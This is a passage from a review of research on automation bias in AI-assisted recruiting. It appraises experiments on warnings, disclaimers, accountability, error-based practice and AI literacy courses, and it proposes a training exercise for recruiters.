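The extra checking was also less consistent than the page counts suggest. Kupfer and colleagues measured time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard for both vacancies, and the warned group differed significantly from the basic group on four of those 18 measures. Three of those four were for the chatbot transcripts for the second vacancy, where nobody could have discovered a planted error. The warned group spent less time on the profiles themselves, averaging 121 seconds against the basic group's 234 for the first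 vacancy and 244 against 285 for the second. The figure of 121 may be a misprint, because the researchers found no significant difference in time despite such a large gap. But neither vacancy's figures suggest that the warning made people study the profiles for longer.

The warned group rated its own decisions higher, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the four questions behind that rating, one asked whether people had considered all the information, and another asked whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them. Someone who opened more pages would therefore rate their decisions higher even if they picked the same applicants.

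Reminding participants of their responsibility did not measurably change how much they checked or what they chose. The responsibility group agreed more strongly than the basic group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 against 2.6 out of 5), but the logs don't show that they checked significantly more. Both this group and the warned group had read that they must verify the assessments. Only the warned group had also read that the system might be wrong. Giving people a reason to check may work better than ordering them to, but Kupfer and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of how much the two groups checked.

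### What the abstract claims and what the sample could show

In the abstract, Kupfer and colleagues recommend telling people about system errors and showing them less aggregated data, to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Their results don't show that these measures improve decisions, because neither the warning nor the more detailed display led to more right choices. The display didn't clearly affect checking either. People who saw only the single match score spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first vacancy), but that page also gave them less to read. The two groups didn't differ in their use of the other pages.

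The abstract also highlights that people who checked more chose better. For the first vacancy, the correlation between detail pages opened and right choices was 0.49. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so this doesn't show that making people check more would improve their choices.

Even if the warning helps people choose better, the experiment would probably have missed the benefit. The warning raised the number of detail pages opened for the first vacancy by 0.67 standard deviations. If the link between opening pages and choosing better were entirely causal, the expected gain would be 0.49 × 0.67 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations, or about a quarter of an applicant. The warned group did better by 0.29 of an applicant on that vacancy and worse by 0.07 on the other. With around 30 people per group, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a gain of 0.33 standard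 deviations.

The task was also too easy to leave much room for improvement. The basic group fell only 0.54 short of a perfect score on the second vacancy, so a warning would have had to prevent nearly all of that group's mistakes for the study to detect its effect reliably. A harder task with 200 applicants might show that the warning helps, or that it makes choices worse. The researchers counted right choices overall, so their results also don't show whether the warning helped people spot the overrated applicants, the underrated one, or neither.

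### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

A vendor could warn recruiters that the tool overstates its confidence, which is more precise than saying "errors might occur". In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice such overconfidence on their own and whether telling them about it helps.

In two experiments, 252 online participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. On their own, people were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 80% for some participants (overconfident), 70% for others (well calibrated) and 60% for the rest (underconfident).

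In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. The researchers then asked them which of the three kinds of AI they had. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, when random guessing would have given about 33%. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Like most recruiters, they had no results to check it against.

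In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants which kind of AI they had and made them tick a box to confirm that they understood. They also told participants whether their final answer was right after each practice photo, and how accurate the AI had been at the end of practice. This time, 74% and 76% identified the miscalibration.

Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback. Among people with the overconfident AI, those who knew about the problem adopted its answer less often (46% instead of 70%). Their rate of misuse (switching to a wrong answer) was lower, at 32% instead of 41%, but their rate of disuse (failing to switch to a right one) was higher, at 80% instead of 73%. Each rate can be compared between groups, but not with the other rate, because the study's definitions don't make clear which cases each one counts.

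People avoided some errors but also rejected some good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With the overconfident AI, final answers were more accurate than first answers by 7.2 percentage points when people were not told about the overconfidence and by 8.0 points when they were, a difference well within chance. With the well-calibrated AI, the improvement was about 12 points in both experiments, so telling people about the overconfidence closed almost none of the gap.

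People also drew the wrong lesson about the AI's ability. Their trust in the overconfident AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although it was as accurate as before. Trust fell even for the underconfident AI. Participants who were told that it was right more often than it claimed trusted its answers less than uninformed participants did (4.4 against 5.0) and didn't adopt them significantly more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for a lack of skill. The wording may also have contributed. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% and achieves 70%, a gap twice as large as that of the AI participants used.

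A recruiter could make the same mistake by taking "overconfident" to mean "bad". If recommendations marked "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time, but she would judge only 60% of those applicants correctly by herself, the software is still more accurate than she is.

The comparison of informed and uninformed people is less reliable than the other results, because the researchers ran the two experiments one after the other and didn't randomly assign people to them. Among participants with the overconfident AI, 36% of the informed group had a master's degree, compared with 12% of the uninformed group. The informed group also got feedback on practice photos, a mild form of error exposure, so the effect of the statement alone is unknown.

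### Knowing about errors and following them anyway

People may already know that automated advice can be wrong and still follow it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the instruments never were. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them.

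These students underestimated the aid, judging about 82% of its instructions to be right when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

In a second experiment, all 144 students heard that the aid could be wrong. One group also heard that they could check its instructions against the instruments, and on average they followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. A second group, told that they must check, followed 3.31. A third group also had to check every instruction, but learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them as well, and followed 2.59. Only the explanation of the two errors made a statistically significant difference. Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction, as was done for half the participants, had no detectable effect, and neither did working in pairs.

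Explaining what kind of mistake people tend to make can help, and this is the most encouraging result for instruction by words alone. But the students who got the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and their task was easier than a recruiter's. They could settle any doubt by checking a gauge that was always right, whereas an applicant's file may not contain the answer.

None of the interventions Skitka tested reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is a bad sign for screening, because a warning beside the A grades does not help the factory wages supervisor with a D if the recruiter has filtered her out of the list.

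### Does it help to hold people responsible?

Kupfer and colleagues had good reason to expect more from the reminder of responsibility. In an earlier flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people held responsible for their overall performance checked the automation more and made better decisions.

The results were less clear for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and held some of them accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link in an analysis after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might achieve little.

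The Graz experiment fits this interpretation, since its participants felt more responsible but didn't measurably check more. Kupfer and colleagues offer two other explanations. People in experiments may expect to be judged whatever instructions they get, so a reminder would add little. Earlier research also suggests that people perform better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision than when they are responsible only for its outcome. For a recruiter, that would mean showing which parts of the file she compared with the job requirements, instead of signing a statement that the decision is hers.

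### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

The most common warning today is a line of small print near a chatbot's answer. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this kind of warning on 186 medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument for the other one, labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their answer. Students who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

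The title overstates the evidence. Even without a warning, the students rejected about 85% of the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a student changing their diagnosis, or that it doubled them. And because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people recognise wrong advice. The warning may have led students to put in more effort. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the unwarned students, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

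A disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 online participants had to answer two hard questions from an American law school admission test and count the chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know the full context.

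The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means that people moved their answers more than halfway towards the advised number. The last two columns show sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the percentages.

| Task | Disclaimer | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions | No | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
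| Law questions | Yes | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the law questions, people who saw the disclaimer were better at telling good advice from bad. On the jar task, the same disclaimer made people follow both good and bad advice less often, but they were no better or worse at telling the two apart.

One plausible reason, as with the explanations that Cohen and colleagues tested, is that people can check an argument about a law question against the text, but can't check a count of partly hidden jellybeans. If so, a disclaimer in hiring software might help only with claims that the recruiter can check against the CV. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the two tasks differed in other ways, including the length of the advice.

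The good result is also fragile. It rests on two law questions, and it was the only significant improvement in appropriate reliance among the several combinations of task and intervention that the researchers tested. The disclaimer didn't significantly change final accuracy on those questions. Participants saw it only four times, whereas a recruiter screening 200 applications in a week would see it 200 times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

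### General and specific warnings

In these experiments, general warnings affected how people worked and felt about their work more than what they decided. Some people opened more pages and rated their own work more highly. Apart from the two law questions, none of the experiments showed that a general warning made people better at telling right output from wrong, and none showed that it improved the choice of applicants. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measures for chatbots and similarly concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims it had produced.

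More specific information seems to help more. The same review describes a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more of an AI's errors, and relied on it more appropriately, after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. This held in three kinds of task. Skitka's explanation of omission and commission errors was also more specific than "Verify", although it described people's mistakes rather than the system's.

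In the Graz experiment, a specific warning could have been "The dashboard does not recognise the title Magister, so check the degrees of low-rated applicants." For the payroll software, it could be "Dates are often wrong when a CV has two columns." From either warning, the recruiter learns which files to open and what to compare, and neither gives her a reason to distrust the other scores. The bias test that some of Wilson's participants took before screening did not include this information, and neither does a standard disclaimer.

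Nobody has yet tested such a warning on recruiters. The warning also requires the vendor or employer to know where the tool fails. That is realistic for a parser that garbles columns, but much less so for a model that reproduces the employer's own habits. A recruiter who checks every two-column CV as instructed may also pay less attention to errors she hasn't been warned about.

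## Does practice on wrong recommendations work better than warnings?

Practice works better than a warning alone, but mainly against the kind of error people have practised on, and only if they find out when they were wrong. The best evidence comes from engineering students in Berlin who ran a simulated spacecraft. No experiment has compared practice with warnings among recruiters. The warned participants in the Graz hiring experiment, for instance, had only read about errors.

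### Meeting a failure in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm and gave a diagnosis and a suggested repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

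All the students were warned that the aid might fail and told to cross-check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but stayed silent during two of the ten for the other. The second group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The experiment therefore compared a warning with the same warning plus practice.

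In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and failed to flag the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. The practised students had also looked at more data while no alarm was showing, making about 19 clicks a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates, 22% and 18%.

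The warned students apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned from practice. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the 80% probably represents eight students. The difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

A recruiter can't count on catching up in the same way. On the spacecraft, an unflagged fault soon pushes the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a recruiter who leaves a good applicant's file unopened sees no sign of the mistake.

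### Practice on one kind of error

At the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice on silent failures had made the practised students watch for those failures, but they did no better than the others on this wrong diagnosis. They hadn't checked the aid's earlier diagnoses any more thoroughly either, and both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant data.

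Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which an automated aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur. But they didn't look at more data when the aid raised no alarm, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis. The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools, and only the diagnosis had failed.

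In screening, an unflagged fault is like a good applicant who gets a D and whose file nobody opens, and a wrong diagnosis is like an A for someone who has never run a payroll. A trainer will probably find the undeserved As first, because they lead to embarrassing interviews. If the Berlin results carry over, a course built on those cases would make recruiters check the As more carefully but leave them just as likely to skip a good applicant with a low grade. Caution about one error might spread to the other more easily in hiring, because both come from the same grade, but nobody has tested that.

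### Looking without seeing

About one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the data needed to disprove it. The proportion was higher in the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), where 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

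Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it still checked the readings, but they spent no longer than usual on them and had stopped thinking about what they saw. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it.

A recruiter could do the same by opening every CV and scrolling to the end, and software that logs her clicks would record a thorough check. A trainer has to ask her what the dates were to find out whether she took them in.

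### Can training prevent automation bias?

A much-cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), seems to rule out training. According to its abstract, automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

In the same year, Manzey's own group published some of the best evidence against taking that literally. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 engineering students the spacecraft task and warned all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. If they accepted it, the alarm stayed red until they found the right repair, so they got feedback from the task itself. Everyone's session ended with a wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

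Nine of the 44 students without the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had met one (4.5%). The difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no early error | Followed it, early error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
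| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After two hours, the result was three against two, too close to show whether any protection remained, but other measures suggest that some did. Throughout the longer sessions, students who had encountered the early error looked up 97.4% of the data needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the error, then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level.

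Training reduced mistakes in these studies but did not eliminate them, so Parasuraman and Manzey are right only if "prevented" means that nobody makes the mistake any more. Meeting a single wrong diagnosis at the start cut later errors by more than three quarters across the whole group, though two students who had met one still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. Instruction can also help a little. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of omission and commission errors, but four in five of Bahner's warned students overlooked a fault.

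### Why practice needs answers

People can see a series of wrong answers and learn nothing if nobody tells them the answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

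When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they relied on the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and an assistant's record made no reliable difference. The questions had only two options, and students in a trial run got 47% of them right, so participants were unlikely to spot the errors on their own. Recruiters screening applicants are mostly in the same position as the group without feedback.

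The participants who did get feedback learned how far to trust an assistant that was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Recruiters have a harder task, because they need to know which of a fairly good tool's outputs to doubt. Li and Steyvers show that people can learn this too under favourable conditions. Their participants found out after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right. Here are the results for those with the overconfident AI:

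| Rounds | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | about 72% | 62% | 0.3 |
| 41–50 | 92% | 19% | 2.3 |

The 72% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy, and the d′ values from the percentages. These people accepted more of the right answers and far fewer of the wrong ones, so they didn't just become more suspicious. The whole session took about nine minutes.

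The conditions were very favourable, though. The AI was overconfident overall, but its confidence was nearly always higher when it was right. Anyone who learned to trust it only above about 75% confidence, instead of 50%, could judge 97% of its answers correctly. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that high confidence meant a likely error, 44% of participants never learned it. Recruiters can't expect their software's confidence scores to separate good recommendations from bad ones nearly as well.

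### Tutorials on a particular model

Other researchers have tried to teach people where a particular model is strong and where it is weak, with mixed results. The choice of examples seems to matter a good deal.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained people to spot fake hotel reviews. Their first experiment had 480 online workers. Some read guidelines, such as that genuine reviewers write more about the layout of the room. Others judged ten example reviews and then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had influenced it. When they judged 20 new reviews without help, trained workers got about 60% right, while the model got over 85%. Workers given any of the five versions of the tutorial did better than untrained workers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two versions.

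The version that combined guidelines with examples was the most popular, and 90% of those who took it called it useful, but it was not one of the two versions that had a significant effect. An employer that judges courses by feedback forms could easily choose the wrong one.

All ten examples in the tutorial happened to be reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the workers could learn how it classified reviews but never saw it make a mistake. A vendor could easily repeat this problem in hiring by training recruiters only on selected cases that the AI scored correctly.

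*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) did include AI failures in its training. The simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers went through nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two similar cases that called for opposite decisions, and wrote down a rule. They then got 15 new questions without feedback, and could either answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI.

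Training did not improve overall scores, which were about 58 out of 100 for both trained and untrained workers. Trained workers scored higher on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6, compared with 57.6 for untrained workers). But they scored lower on the questions they handed to the AI (50.7, compared with 57.8), because they more often handed over questions that the AI got wrong. The comparison put trained workers at a disadvantage, because only untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

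Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote correct rules. Some rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good on musicians. Workers with correct rules scored about nine points higher than those without, though they may already have been better at the task. Even they often failed to follow their rules.

A later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), gave participants the rules instead of asking them to work the rules out. An algorithm searched earlier decisions for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Participants then learned these descriptions with examples.

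Training improved accuracy on one of two tasks. When people used the AI to look for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads, they were right 77.2% of the time without training and 82.6% with it. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time. On multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, training made no difference (74.4% with it, 75.0% without). The AI was far better at these questions than people working alone, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants may have had little to learn from the training.

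Mozannar and colleagues recorded how often people used the AI's answer, but not whether they used it more when it was right. The gain on the traffic-light task could therefore have come from people using fewer wrong answers, more right ones or both. A version of the training that left out some steps and used a different method to find groups of cases produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance.

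### When the error looks like everything else

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing the problem of AI scores that are confident but wrong. Its 272 online participants predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten cases and did another 40 for money, learning after every decision whether they had been right. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people.

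The researchers chose the cases so that the AI made eight errors in the main task. In four of them, the extra figure was low and gave a fair warning. In the other four, it was misleadingly high. The table compares people who saw one of these figures with people who saw only the AI's answer:

| AI's answer | Odds of following it, with confidence shown | Odds of following it, with accuracy for similar people shown |
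|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Wrong, low figure | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| Wrong, high figure | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Participants who saw either figure were right about 82% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the answer, so the figures helped overall. But they also made people more likely to follow the errors that looked most certain. Feedback after every decision did not fix this, and could not easily have done so, because a high figure usually meant the answer was right and nobody could have identified the four exceptions from the figure alone.

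Feedback taught Li and Steyvers' participants to use a clue that separated right recommendations from wrong ones, but Behzad's participants had no such clue for the confident errors. Even with feedback, a recruiter can therefore learn to catch a confident error only if the file contains another sign of it, such as a two-column layout.

### How long the effect lasts and how far it carries

None of these experimenters retested people days or weeks after the training. The longest test was the two-hour session in Berlin. By the end, the students who had encountered an error still checked more, but the difference in errors had nearly vanished. Recruiters would need the effect to last for months, through long runs of grades that look fine.

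Part of the problem is remembering the guidelines. In interviews before their main experiments, Lai and colleagues found that people who had read the guidelines wanted to keep them in view while judging reviews, because there were too many to remember. In the Wikipedia experiment, workers could see their own rules throughout the test. A short list of guidelines beside the recruiter's screen would be easy to provide.

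There is little evidence on whether practice carries over to situations it didn't cover, and what exists is not encouraging. In the Berlin study, practice on one of the aid's functions didn't carry over to the other. In the Wikipedia experiment, trained workers did no better than untrained ones on topics that the examples hadn't covered (70.9 against 72.9), though there were few such questions.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) compares practice on AI errors to a vaccine. In research on persuasion, people who have met a weakened version of a misleading argument resist the full version better than people who have only heard reasons for their own view. This resistance extends to arguments they haven't met. Komissarov argues that people likewise need to experience being fooled by an AI, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the theory on AI errors. The Berlin experiments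 support the claim that experience works better than instruction, but count against the hope that experience with one kind of error protects people from others.

Recruiters would also need retraining when the software changes. If the vendor replaces the parser, a recruiter may keep checking two-column CVs that the new parser reads correctly, while new errors appear elsewhere.

### An exercise for recruiters

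The following exercise is an illustration of how an employer could apply these findings. Nobody has tested it.

The trainer collects 20 past applications for payroll jobs and removes the names. Each application needs a known answer. The trainer usually can't know how well the person would have done the job, so the answer is whether the application meets the requirements in the advert. Two experienced colleagues decide this without seeing the grade and mark the lines in the file that prove it. They leave out cases on which sensible people could disagree, like the army paymaster.

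Twelve of the 20 grades in the exercise are right and eight are wrong. Four of the wrong grades are too high and four are too low, because practice on one kind of error may not help with the other. Some of the right grades are for CVs that resemble the misgraded ones, such as a two-column CV that the software read correctly. Otherwise recruiters might learn to reject the grade of every two-column CV instead of checking its dates. The trainer also tells recruiters roughly how common errors are in real work, and that they are more common in the exercise.

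For each application, the recruiter goes through four steps:

1. She reads the advert and the application without the grade and decides whether to invite the person.
2. She sees the grade and the software's summary, and decides again.
3. She writes down the line in the file that settled the matter.
4. She immediately learns the right answer, the line that proves it and what the software got wrong, if anything.

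Her first decision shows how good she is without help, and whether the grade changed her mind and in which direction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a tutorial on wrong AI advice that was partly meant to correct people who overrate their own skill. Writing down the line helps keep her from looking at it without taking it in. After every wrong grade, she also writes a short rule, such as "two columns: check the dates", and the trainer corrects rules that are too broad.

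The score has to count both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong grades and rejecting right ones. Here are three invented results. The last column shows how many correct decisions each recruiter would make per 100 real applications if the software is right 80% of the time and she makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as in the exercise.

| Recruiter | Right grades accepted (of 12) | Overrated applicants caught (of 4) | Underrated applicants caught (of 4) | Correct in the exercise (of 20) | Correct per 100 in real work |
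|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only high grades | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Distrusts every grade | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 62 |
| Checks the right details | 11 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 88 |
| Accepts every grade unread | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 80 |

The recruiter who checks only high grades and the one who distrusts every grade both score 13, so a trainer who looked only at the total would miss that they need different help. The first should practise on applicants with a C or D, and the second should look again at the five right grades she rejected. Both outscore the recruiter who accepts every grade, but the total would not show the trainer that both would make more mistakes than her in real work, where wrong grades are rarer.

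Luck matters a lot with so few cases. Accepting one more correct grade adds almost seven points to the last column, so the results are more informative about a group of recruiters than about any one of them.

A month or two later, the recruiters judge 20 new applications and get no feedback until the end. The set includes familiar kinds of error, to check whether the training has lasted, and one kind they haven't practised on, to check whether it carries over. Going by the Berlin experiments, they will probably miss the new kind more often, and it would then need its own practice cases.

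## Does a general course in AI literacy protect people from wrong output?

A general course in AI literacy probably gives little protection against a wrong score. People who have taken one still follow wrong AI output, and the few experiments with an untrained comparison group had mixed results. Employers still have a reason to like such courses, because the same lecture on how AI works and fails can be given to every recruiter in the company, while a set of practice applications suits one tool and one kind of job.

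Nobody seems to have tested such a course on recruiters. The evidence comes from consultants, school pupils and doctors, and from HR managers who rated their own knowledge of AI.

### Trained consultants did no better

In an experiment with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026) gave 373 of the firm's consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4, then the best model available, would get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet in the case looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

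*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some consultants worked alone, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. In the training, consultants learned how to write good instructions for GPT-4, saw an example, and tried GPT-4 on a similar case they had just solved by themselves. They also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of task.

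| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The difference in correct answers between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level, so the training may not have done any harm. But it is hard to argue that it helped, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 22 percentage points worse with training to 1 point better.

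Another 385 consultants did tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch. The training did help a little on these tasks. Trained consultants scored 5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for those who used GPT-4 without training and 4.38 for those without AI. The training may have made people readier to use GPT-4's output, which helped when the output was good. That would be a shift in the criterion, with no gain in sensitivity. The experiment can't confirm this, because no consultant did both kinds of task.

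The session was mostly about getting more out of GPT-4, so it doesn't isolate the effect of teaching people its limits. The caution was still more specific than a standard disclaimer because it named the kind of task where GPT-4 would struggle, but it didn't identify where in the case the error was likely to be. An instruction such as "Compare the spreadsheet with the interview notes" might have worked better, but nobody tried it.

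The last row of the table shows that graders who didn't know the right answer found the GPT-4 users' arguments more coherent and persuasive, even among consultants who had reached the wrong conclusion. If the same happens in hiring, a manager who checks recruiters' written reasons may be most impressed by those who copied a bad recommendation along with its explanation.

### Reading about errors and practising on them

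*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in Estonia with students in their last year of school. The students were randomly assigned either to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. They then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the experiment, students who had read the text also rejected more of the correct advice.

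A workshop for younger pupils had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 from the same French school who didn't. Two days after the workshop, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to put to the chatbot. The pupils didn't know that half of these questions left out important information, which made the chatbot likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

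The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the flawed questions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When pupils used a flawed question, those from the workshop asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

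Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop sometimes replaced a good question with their own, and when they did, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they kept it. Workshop pupils who replaced a good question scored no lower. The untrained pupils resemble the hiring managers who overruled a sound job test, since they were willing to intervene but didn't know what to change.

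The evidence for the workshop is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended and one group may have been better at science to begin with. Clerc and colleagues also had to leave out another 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop group scored higher on the measure closest to sensitivity, which is how well pupils distinguished good suggested questions from flawed ones (a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance.

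The workshop also included much more than general knowledge. In small groups, pupils predicted whether a question would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the question. This resembles the practice that worked for the Berlin engineering students, though on different tasks from the ones in the test. The Estonian students only read. The practice may have made the difference, but the two experiments also differed in the pupils' ages, the length of the teaching and the kind of error. Pupils who get an incomplete answer from a chatbot have a reason to ask another question, but a wrong answer to a maths puzzle looks complete, as does a letter grade.

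### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

All 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. That is far more training than most employers would pay for. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical sources.

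The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half the doctors. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those shown no errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

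These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Participants did not have to consult ChatGPT's advice, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% in each group did.

The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

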